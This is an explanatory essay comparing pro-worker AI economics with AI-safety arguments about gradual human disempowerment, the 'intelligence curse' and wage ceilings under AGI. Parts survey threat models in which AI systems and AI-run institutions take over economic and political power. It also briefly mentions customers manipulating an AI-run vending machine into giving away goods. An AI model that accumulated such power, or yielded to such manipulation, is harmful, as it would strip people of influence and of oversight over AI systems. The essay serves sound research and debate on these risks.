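# Pro-worker AI and the risk of human disempowerment

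## What do the pro-worker economists want, and what loss of power do they fear?

Pro-worker AI is artificial intelligence that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The economists who promote it think that technology companies build too many systems that do people's work for them and too few that let people do more. They want governments to change the kinds of AI that companies develop and buy, rather than rely only on redistribution afterwards. They worry about both wages and power, since people whose work nobody needs have little to bargain with. Their worry about power is close to that of AI safety writers who fear gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state.

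Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and David Autor, three of the main pro-worker economists, work at MIT. Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson, according to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, and they often write with Autor, a labour economist. Erik Brynjolfsson, another of the main pro-worker economists, directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford. He expects much larger productivity gains from AI than Acemoglu does, but according to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu says the two agree on many things, including the need to redirect AI towards complementing people.

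Automation means using machines to do tasks that people did before. Augmentation means using machines to extend what people can do, so that people remain part of the work. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that the labour share in the United States fell from 58 to 52 percent between 1981 and 2016, and from 74 to 46 percent within manufacturing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically valuable work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most such work.

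### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) explains the fear that workers will lose power. Its title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks this goal of imitating humans has shaped AI research ever since, and that workers lose power step by step as a result.

A machine that copies what a person already does can replace that person, and managers who have such a machine will often make the swap. If a machine instead lets people do something new, the employer needs both the person and the machine. Both kinds of machine raise output per hour of work. But workers whom a machine replaces lose their pay, while an employer pays more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel.

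Workers lose bargaining power next. Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which holds that whoever controls an asset essential to a business can demand a higher income and a say in decisions. For many workers, that asset is what they know. Nobody can transfer ownership of the knowledge in a person's head, and no one person knows enough to run even a medium-sized company. This kept useful knowledge, and with it economic and political power, spread across many people. Once a company has the same knowledge in digital form, it can own, move and concentrate it.

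The last step creates the trap, because people whose work is no longer needed would depend on whoever controls the machines. A fully automated economy could in principle share its output with everyone, but these people would be in a poor position to object if the controllers later chose to give them less. Concentrated wealth also tends to concentrate political power, which would make it harder to correct this through politics. Brynjolfsson draws a parallel with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the bargain once they had gained power.

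A single parallel is weak support for the political step, and Brynjolfsson doesn't measure how much influence workers have lost so far. The economic steps are better supported because they rely on standard bargaining theory.

Acemoglu had already described the problem as one of power in *Harms of AI* (2021). He listed excessive automation, downward pressure on wages and damage to democratic discourse among the possible harms of AI's current path, and traced them to its use "to empower corporations and governments against workers and citizens". He warned that these harms might become irreversible, but acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that they were imminent or substantial. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) return to the subject only briefly. They argue that automation raises capital's share of income, that a small part of the population owns most capital, and that concentrated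 wealth strains democratic government.

### What makes a technology pro-worker

Most of the three economists' 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution concerns the alternative, pro-worker technologies, which they define as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their view, expertise earns a good wage when a valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, chiefly because a guard needs one to three days of training and a controller needs years.

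Acemoglu and colleagues then sort technologies into five kinds.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
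| Automation: machines take over tasks | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on experts' tasks | Pulse oximeter | Up for entrants, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task creation: work appears that needs new expertise | Ethernet, fibre optics | Up | Up | Yes |

An electrician with a faster tool gets more done, but if the price of cable installation falls faster than output rises, electricians earn less. Levelling helps some workers and hurts others. A pulse oximeter lets a technician read a patient's blood oxygen in moments, which once took a blood draw, a laboratory and a doctor or nurse, so the skills of the people who did that work become less scarce. New task creation adds demand for knowledge that nobody needed before. Ethernet and fibre-optic cable gave electricians harder work that required new training,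 and increased people's share of the total work relative to machines.

The test is therefore stricter than the everyday meaning of "augmentation". A tool can fail it even if it makes workers faster and leaves them in charge of the job. Brynjolfsson uses "augmentation" to mean enabling people to do things they never could before, which is closer to new task creation than to the "labour-augmenting" row.

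Two centuries of automation ought to have driven the labour share towards zero, yet in the United States it rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and colleagues explain this mainly by the creation of new work, which is why they put so much weight on new tasks. More than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. After 1980, however, the new work mostly went to different people from those who had lost the old tasks. Automation hit factory and clerical workers hardest, while much of the new work appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require far more schooling.

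Three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate the categories. The United States had 161,000 such mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000.

The Automator uses helmet cameras, microphones and thermal sensors to guide an uncertified worker through aircraft inspection and repair. Its makers hope to replace that worker with a robot. Until then, the job requires basic tools and a willingness to follow directions, so airlines have no reason to keep paying for certified skill. Pay would fall even if cheaper maintenance led airlines to hire more people. The tool would also open the job to people who now earn less elsewhere, which Acemoglu and colleagues count as a benefit.

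A mechanic who uses the Assistant still needs training and experience. The mechanic uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes, gets suggestions for tests and procedures, and leaves the paperwork to the software. Practice on simulated cases brings beginners to expert level sooner. Mechanics can now tackle rare and complex faults that were beyond them, which is new work. But beginners can also do what only senior colleagues used to do, so the seniors face more competition. The economists judge that this tool comes much closer to pro-worker AI, though it also has some levelling effect.

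Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job. Demand for that work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so newcomers can gain without hurting existing workers. Only Liftoff qualifies as pro-worker without reservation, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that such tools may be rare. They add that in a few years today's trainees will be the established workers, and may resent a similar tool that trains new competitors.

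Real tools are harder to classify. Engineers who use an AI assistant from the company Schneider Electric reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time, but no data exist on their wages. The evidence is firmer for a Chinese delivery platform, where the gap in customer reviews between hearing-impaired couriers and their colleagues closed after developers added a chatbot that converts text to speech and speech to text. Acemoglu and colleagues count this as pro-worker, but by their own table it looks more like levelling, because other couriers were already phoning customers. This suggests that few existing tools meet the strict test.

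### Why companies build so few of these tools

Acemoglu and colleagues think that incentives discourage firms from adopting tools that make workers more productive. Managers may automate to weaken a union or to win back "rents", the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Staff whose special knowledge keeps a profitable product going earn such rents. A manager can gain by making them replaceable even if total output falls, as long as the shareholders' share rises enough to more than offset the loss. This is the bargaining step of the Turing Trap inside a single company. In support of this, Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo found that firms target high-rent tasks for automation.

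Developers sell what those managers buy. The leading AI companies are organised around automation software, and start-ups build on the leaders' platforms and hope to sell to them, so early choices persist, which economists call path dependence. The pursuit of AGI also favours automation. Acemoglu and colleagues regard it as an ideology that has taken hold in computer science. They doubt that AGI is near, but a firm that expects it soon has little reason to invest in tools for workers.

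Brynjolfsson also has a simpler explanation for the focus on automation. Existing human tasks are easy to specify, performance on them is easy to measure, and a manager can hand them to a machine without redesigning the business. American tax law also encourages automation by taxing wages more heavily than capital gains. In 2021, the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains.

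Acemoglu and colleagues rely on anecdotal evidence for the investment shortfall and admit that no authoritative estimate of its size exists. In the Brookings text, they write that market failures lead to "systematic underinvestment"; in the working-paper version, they write only that these failures "may" lead to underinvestment.

They suggest nine directions for policy:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to favour tools that support staff.
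2. Build AI expertise inside government.
3. Give research grants for AI that works well with people.
4. Run prize competitions among developers.
5. Tax hiring and training on the same terms as equipment and software.
6. Enforce antitrust law against dominant AI firms.
7. Give workers a say in how employers use AI.
8. Protect workers' and creators' expertise from unpaid use as training data.
9. Loosen occupational licensing, so that nurse practitioners, for instance, can do more with AI tools.

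In a debate that Gans (2026) collected as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Acemoglu argued that democratic institutions, not experts alone, should decide AI's direction. That assumes workers still have the political influence to decide it.

### Objections from other economists

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's work can augment another's, so they reject the idea that automation hurts workers and augmentation helps them. Most London taxi drivers used to study for three to four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps made that skill less valuable and drivers' wages fell, but a map and a dispatch app let almost anyone with a car do the work. AI diagnosis might likewise reduce doctors' pay premium and give nurses more career options.

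Their model makes the condition exact. A product needs two tasks in equal amounts, so output is Y = min(y₁, y₂). Only skilled workers, whose number they set at 1, do the first task well, while anyone in a workforce of size α can do the second. Before AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks, and wages in the sector total at most 1. An AI then takes over the first task at cost c per unit, and splitting up the job wastes a fraction β of output. Each worker has two hours, so total wages can reach 2α(1 − β)(1 − c), which is 3.36 when α = 3, β = 0.2 and c = 0.3. Acemoglu's version, which they built on, assumed that every worker is skilled (α = 1). In that case, a high enough β or c pushes wages down. They call the good outcome a Turing Transformation and the bad one a Turing Trap. The model also has a result that supports Brynjolfsson, which is that the possibility of adopting the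 AI weakens skilled workers in wage negotiations even where a firm decides against it.

The best reply uses the same taxi example. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ride-hailing apps benefited customers and gave work to far more people than they hurt, but still refuse to call the apps pro-worker. American drivers' average earnings fell from 67 percent of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018, probably because knowing the streets was no longer a scarce skill, and driverless taxis are now taking over the driving too. The newcomers' gain lasts only while machines leave them another part of the job to do. It also depends on whether the owners of AI capture the value, which Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge is an open question. And workers in a job that anyone can do have little bargaining power, unless employers run short of people altogether, as they do in the model.

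Joshua Gans, one of the three, later argued in a 2026 newsletter post that the definition itself contains a paradox. Expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives many people wider capabilities tends to make those capabilities cheaper. Universal schooling made literacy less valuable to the few who already had it, yet nobody calls schooling anti-worker. Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance whether a tool will help or hurt workers, and he dismisses the nine policies as a "laundry list" with no clear link to a market failure. Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, takes the doubt about prediction further. Cash machines took over bank tellers' tasks, yet they helped teller employment because banks wanted more branches. The iPhone doesn't imitate a teller, but mobile banking reduced the need for branches, and tellers lost their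 jobs.

A fair answer to the paradox is that a skill can also gain value when demand for it grows. New tasks create demand for skills that hardly anyone has yet, so nobody has to keep others out. Acemoglu and colleagues don't treat levelling as harmful either, since they support looser licensing, which would encourage it. They judge a tool by whether it makes expertise "more useful rather than less necessary".

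They concede that it is hard to predict which technologies will be pro-worker, because most real ones combine several of the five kinds. They guess that an AI assistant for custodial workers and the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers rely on similar technology, and differ mainly in what the employer wants from it. Brynjolfsson had already argued in 2022 that, since officials cannot define in advance which innovations augment people, governments should set broad incentives, as a carbon tax does for clean energy, and leave the choice of tools to firms.

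That answer works well for equal tax treatment and antitrust. It works much less well for grants, prizes and public purchasing, where an official has to choose a tool and so has to judge how it will affect workers. Tadepalli divides the nine proposals in much the same way, and would call the tax and competition measures redistribution. He goes too far there, because a tax change that makes people cheaper relative to machines also affects which machines firms want to buy.

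## How do the disempowerment arguments go beyond the economists' worry?

The pro-worker economists rely on democratic governments to redirect AI. Some writers on AI safety doubt that governments would keep listening to voters once they no longer needed those voters' work, taxes or military service. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect power to pass to the states and companies that control AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think the people running those states and companies could also lose control, even if no AI system tries to take it.

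### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, states and cultures give people what they want as often as they do. People push for it deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. They call this explicit alignment, but they suspect that institutions' dependence on people matters more. A company needs staff, an army needs soldiers and a government needs taxpayers, so each has to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. It also restrains dictators, since their police may refuse to fire on a crowd.

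Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the thinking around them. If AI can do the thinking as well, people will have less influence over employers, governments and culture. Workers without wages have little to spend and cannot put pressure on employers by striking. A government funded by taxes on AI profits gains less from schools, and one with automated surveillance and weapons does not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. An ideology that ruined its followers used to fade along with them, but AI systems that write, spread and consume ideas could keep it going.

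Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60 percent and say it has been remarkably stable for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with the decline that Acemoglu and colleagues report. The disempowerment argument holds either way, because it requires only that the share is large today and small later. But if the share has been falling since the 1980s, researchers could check whether ordinary people's political influence fell with it. Kulveit and colleagues don't carry out that test, though they propose measures of human influence for future research.

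They name four pressures that push firms to hand work and decisions to AI:

- **Competition.** A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that decides faster without it.
- **Scalability.** A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
- **Governance gaps.** An employer of people has to deal with minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, and an owner of AI systems faces few equivalents.
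- **Anticipatory disinvestment.** People and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to have soon. Fewer people then have those skills, which gives employers another reason to automate.

The pro-worker economists also criticize lopsided taxes and self-fulfilling expectations, but they see competition differently. Acemoglu and colleagues think managers sometimes automate even when doing so lowers total output, so better incentives could raise output and improve jobs at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to win because it works better, putting any firm or country that keeps people in charge at a disadvantage. They therefore regard limits on AI as mostly stopgaps that will fail unless many countries adopt them together.

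The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People would stay rich, or grow richer, through shares or government payments, and national income would be high, but their part in economic decisions would shrink towards nothing. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural version to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art has flourished with modern tools while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

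In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities, even if entertainment stays cheap. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers might stop serving customers who have little money. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, and think it could end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can do harm as well as good. A healthy state could rein in the economy, or a healthy culture the state, but they give the example of tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public opinion. AI companies could lobby for looser rules, earn more as a result, and lobby harder. A remedy in one area can also create problems in another. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, they come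 to depend on its payments while it no longer depends on their taxes. If it polices AI-made content to protect culture, it gains control over what citizens know.

A critic points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that these loops could equally keep a healthy society healthy. They amplify whatever change is under way, so the direction has to come from the four pressures. Kulveit and colleagues argue in general terms that those pressures are strong, but they never estimate how strong.

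### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine start by imagining a chief executive in 2030 who can spend $10,000 a year on an AI system that does a junior employee's work 20 percent faster and 10 percent better. Laptops never threatened analysts in this way, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English and expect it back finished. Most firms wouldn't fire anyone at first, but they would hire fewer graduates. Then they would stop entry-level hiring altogether, and managers would use a recession or a bad quarter to lay people off. Better systems would then replace the managers too, until only the top executives remained, and a few firms would replace even them.

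Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They apply it mainly to large white-collar firms and accept that regulation, unions and sceptical bosses could slow it. They describe the firm with no people as their most speculative step.

Talented outsiders would also lose their chance to rise. Today an investor who wants results has to find and persuade people with rare talent, many of whom care about things other than money. Once the best researcher is an AI system, anyone who can pay for the computing power can run a copy, so whoever is rich at that point could keep their position permanently.

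Drago and Laine then compare the AI economy to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Such states often neglect their people, a pattern economists call the resource curse, because their rulers gain little from educating citizens. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Rulers who get their money from AI would have the same incentive, and Drago and Laine expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger, since oil runs out and still needs some workers. They suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5 percent in rich countries in 2022. A rise towards the shares that oil states get from oil would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

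They sum up their remedy as "avert, diffuse, democratize". Averting means protecting the world against pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They want this protection for its own sake, but also because a government would probably respond to a disaster by centralising AI. Whoever controlled the centralised AI would have little need for other people. Democratising means making institutions more responsive and harder to corrupt, so that voters can override the new incentives.

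Diffusing has two stages. In the first, developers build tools that augment people, so that many different people keep producing value and gain wealth, data and experience in the AI economy. Drago and Laine "don't pretend that human augmentation can be an infinitely durable fix", but want to extend this stage for as long as possible. In the second, AI outcompetes people at most work, and each person has AI agents aligned to that person's aims. The agents draw on their user's taste and local knowledge, and earn income for that person. The state taxes the person, and the law bars AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

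The second stage would be an attempt to recreate by law the protection that, in Brynjolfsson's account, workers got from their own knowledge. But a company can switch off an AI agent, and a government can confiscate one. If AI comes to judge better than its users, they may contribute nothing except their legal ownership of the agents. Their protection would then depend entirely on the institutions that protect ownership, whose incentives Drago and Laine distrust. Drago and Laine accept that institutions will matter more as human work matters less, but this dependence makes the second stage much weaker than the first.

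Using AI to assist workers rather than replace them may not preserve much human influence either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams accept outputs that don't reflect human values, and the teams win because they are more efficient, important work could gradually stop reflecting those values while people still hold the jobs. This is a conjecture, but it shows why employment figures alone can't measure influence.

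### Where they part from the Turing Trap

| Question | Turing Trap | Gradual disempowerment | Intelligence curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains the power? | Owners of the machines | AI systems and AI-run institutions, perhaps with no person in charge | States and companies that control AI |
| Can people reverse the loss? | With difficulty, since they have little left to bargain with | Effectively not, once it has gone far enough | Probably not after AI replaces labour |
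| Would redistribution suffice? | In principle, but the owners could go back on it | No, because people would depend on the state | Only with unusually good government |
| Would it suffice to align each AI with its maker's intentions? | No, since obedient machines replace workers just as well | No, since institutions could still drift away from people | No, though aligning AI to each user would help |

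*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and also lose, for good, every realistic means of regaining it. By that standard, the Turing Trap need not be permanent, because workers with no bargaining power at their jobs may still have votes, and soldiers may still refuse orders. The two newer arguments are bleaker because they describe scenarios in which people lose these means as well.

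The three disagree about redistribution less than they seem to, since all of them doubt its political feasibility more than whether it could be funded. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history which finds that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and hardly ever from deliberate political choice. They add that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't. The critic in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* addresses the worry about dependence by suggesting that the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody's income depended on a yearly decision. A later government could still seize the capital, but taking something people already own is harder than cutting a benefit.

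The sharpest dispute is over who ends up with power. The critic agrees that most people could lose theirs, but doubts that everyone would. AI systems own nothing by default, so money that no longer goes to wages goes to the humans who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If AI does what they intend, they can ask it whether they are about to lose control, and they have strong reason to work together to prevent that. The critic guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment succeeds is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

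Kulveit replied in the comments under the post that formal owners can lose control of what they own. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit also expects a government's AI to serve the institution rather than the person at its head, because an AI personally loyal to a president would turn a republic into a dictatorship. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* likewise treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if AI is aligned to its user and developer, since people would voluntarily give AI more and more power.

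The example of kings supports the critic more than Kulveit. As another commenter noted, Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave up power with those precedents in mind. That looks more like a takeover than a gradual, unnoticed loss of power. Kulveit and colleagues have yet to describe concretely how leaders with obedient AI and strong reasons to keep control would lose it. For an ordinary worker, though, it makes little difference whether power ends up with a few owners or with nobody. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy, because wider ownership and antitrust law address concentrated power, while rules that require human oversight address the handover to machines.

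### Does political influence depend on being useful?

All three arguments assume that people have a say largely because others need them. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, an essay about losing power to AI, puts this as a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say in politics if it can fight or withhold work that matters, and can organise to do so. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to act together. Soviet workers were literate and essential, but the state watched and censored every means of communication. Services make up about 80 percent of the French economy, yet strikes in the rest can paralyse the country, so the essayist thinks office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers. The essayist admits that this last claim is hard to falsify, because if it is true, democracies could look perfectly safe until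 machines take over the last essential jobs.

If the formula is right, a technology could pass the economists' test for pro-worker AI without giving workers much leverage. It could raise the value of human expertise by creating well-paid new work for fitness instructors, craft brewers and podcasters, but a strike by these workers would not disrupt essential services.

Some historical evidence supports the premise. Drago and Laine report that scarce bronze weapons gave power to a small elite in chariots, and that cheaper iron later armed whole armies, after which power spread and inequality fell. Kulveit and colleagues cite research linking the need for taxpayers and soldiers to wider political rights. These are broad correlations, and many other things changed over the same centuries.

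Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and Congo about a third from mining, so the share of revenue can't explain why one is rich and free and the other poor and badly governed. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to its government, which had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, long before the country found oil. Its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per person. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after an oil discovery, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, counts Norway, Australia and Chile among the countries that don't fit the curse, but he is discussing whether oil and gas crowd out manufacturing, not whether governments neglect their citizens.

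Norway therefore counts against the strong claim that governments look after only those who pay for them. But it doesn't show how a state would treat its people if it could do without them, because Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil and needs people to run the country.

Fear of revolt, like reliance on taxes, can lead autocrats to look after their citizens. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's record contradicts *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, which lists Oman among the rentier states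 where most citizens live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences between countries by how seriously rulers fear revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who gives way to threats can return to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolt much less threatening. If they are right, Oman's example is not very reassuring, because AI would also remove the leverage that helped its people.

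The essayist raises a better counterexample, pensioners. Retired baby boomers have no jobs, yet the essayist calls them the most powerful group in every Western country and suggests that the people with the jobs and the guns tolerate this because they don't want chaos. The essayist only asserts that ranking, but governments clearly do pay attention to voters who no longer work.

But pensioners live among workers, who have retired parents and expect pensions of their own. The state needs those workers, so it has reason to keep the pension promises they care about. The example of pensioners shows that a person can keep political influence without being useful, but it doesn't show what happens when hardly anyone is useful. Pensioners are also more vulnerable than workers. One participant in the debate with the critic observed that people who lose their savings can recover if they can still earn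 a wage, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out politics. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Past technologies provoked movements and countermovements, and he expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and explain why they might fail, so the charge is somewhat too strong, but they do give resistance little weight.

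This objection is less reassuring if a workers' movement forms only after employers stop needing workers, because it could not rely on strikes as past movements have. *Position* therefore urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive. That advice fits the Norwegian case, where the institutions were in place before oil was discovered.

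## Can augmentation last as AI approaches general capability?

A strike hurts an employer only if work stops when people do. Workers who use AI may look safe on this count because AI raises their output. What matters to the employer, though, is how much the AI would produce without them. Keeping a worker beside an AI system pays only if

P − A ≥ w

where P is the hourly value of what the pair produces, A is what the AI produces alone, and w is what an hour of the worker's time costs.

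Take an invented case, a claims handler who costs an insurer $25 an hour and works with an AI system that improves over time.

| Stage | AI alone | Pair | Worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes mistakes that the handler often catches | $100 | $130 | $30 |
| The AI improves | $150 | $155 | $5 |
| Waiting for the handler slows the AI down | $150 | $148 | −$2 |

In the first row, the handler is worth hiring. In the second, the insurer would save $20 an hour by running the AI alone, even though the handler and the AI together produce 19 percent more than before and augmentation seems to be going well. In the third, the delay reduces output by more than the handler's corrections add, so even an unpaid volunteer would lower output.

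The example assumes that the AI can run without the handler, that the figures already allow for its running costs, and that the handler's pay stays at $25. If pay could fall to $5, the handler in the second row might keep the job, provided the law allowed that wage and a person could live on it. The example also leaves out what else the insurer could do with the computing power.

Economists who expect people to keep working start from that last point. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage holds that two countries can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Similar reasoning applies to AI because computing power that does one job can't do another at the same time. Suppose an AI could do an hour of a receptionist's work with computing power that would earn $12 in drug research. An employer would pay a person up to $12 for that hour and leave the computing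 power for research. The receptionist keeps a job that AI could do, but at a wage no higher than the machine's cost. If a better system later needs only $3 worth of computing power, the maximum wage falls to $3.

### An economy with a ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what this ceiling would mean for a whole economy with AGI. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", will eventually be enough to do any useful work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Markets are competitive, so firms arrange production to get the most output and pay workers what they add. The amount of any task that gets done is

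X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute devoted to the task, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human work.

Restrepo then separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, and he suggests academic economics may be too. In the model, firms eventually automate every bottleneck, even where people have a comparative advantage. The supply of human labour is fixed, so a bottleneck that only people worked on would eventually hold back everything else, and firms would gain by putting compute into it. People may go on working in bottlenecks alongside AI, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

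In the long run, a worker who competes with AI earns

W = A × CEU

Here A is the output from one more unit of compute (not the A of the earlier condition), and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replicate the most computationally demanding work the person can do. People in supplementary jobs that firms leave to humans earn less than their own ceiling, because otherwise firms would automate those jobs too. Wages stay above zero but stop growing with the economy, and the labour share falls towards zero.

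Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second and that the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, a total that might one day reach 10⁵⁴. On these figures, today's computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The end state is therefore a long way off if AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, but much closer if it needs far less.

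Total wages nevertheless never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If markets already place people where they add most, these workers must be adding at least that much in the AGI economy. Some individuals' pay can still drop.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument is weaker if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to bid for them against the AGI economy. He answers that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land. The argument also assumes that firms automate only when it raises output, and Acemoglu and colleagues think managers often automate to cut workers' rents instead. The ceiling on wages is more likely to hold, because it requires only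 that employers can switch to a cheaper machine.

The path to this end state depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate each task as soon as they can, and wages jump up or down. People who do work that AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, because their scarce skill limits what everyone else can produce. That premium disappears at once when AI can do the last of their tasks. High pay for experts who work with AI is therefore poor evidence that they will keep that role.

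### When steering stops being the better policy

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask how long governments should keep trying to direct innovation towards workers. In their model, an innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour, labour receives a large share of the income from the goods concerned, and the workers who gain are relatively poor. Steering is worth more where the social safety net is inefficient. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering rises up to a threshold and then declines, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. The remaining steering should then aim more at human well-being than at making workers productive.

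As wages fall, the benefit of a policy that raises pay by 10 percent can rise and then fall. A worker earning $40,000 a year gains $4,000. If pay has dropped to $20,000, the gain is only $2,000, but that may matter more to someone who now struggles with rent. At $2,000 a year, the gain is $200, and a modest payment from the machines' output would do far more good.

In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Anton Korinek describes steering as a way to gain time. He wants governments to favour AI that complements workers now, while building institutions for a future in which wages no longer support most people. One of his proposals is a universal income that starts small and grows with income from sources other than work. He warns that cheap machines could push wages below subsistence. This warning is easiest to reconcile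 with Restrepo's result if land or energy is scarce, because Restrepo's guarantee for wages fails in that case.

The threshold is a level of labour's value, not a date, so an economy could reach it in a few years or many decades. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, which draws on a model by Korinek and others, illustrates the range of possible outcomes for the United States in 2030. If AI no more than doubles the normal rate of economic growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise. Knowledge workers' pay and job prospects suffer in the scenarios where growth is faster than any in economic history.

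Korinek and Stiglitz thus support the pro-worker programme for a period, but they give a reason to expect that period to end. When it does, workers could already be in the Turing Trap, with little power to demand redistribution.

### Does automation have to be nearly flawless?

Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AI will soon reach the later rows of the claims handler's table. They argue that an automation tool has to work almost perfectly almost all the time, because people won't accept a spreadsheet that invents values or a robot surgeon that freezes during a bypass. Customers talked one AI-run vending machine into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A tool that helps a person can have many more faults and still be useful. A stethoscope, for example, improves a doctor's diagnosis without being infallible, because the doctor supplies the judgement. AI's flexibility makes it a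 good adviser but also makes it less trustworthy than conventional software when it works alone. The economists conclude that, at least for now, AI will more often be better at collaboration than at automation.

This argument is convincing for surgery, where a single failure can kill, but much less so for work that someone can easily check and redo. It also depends on the person catching the AI's mistakes without overriding its correct answers, which people often fail to do.

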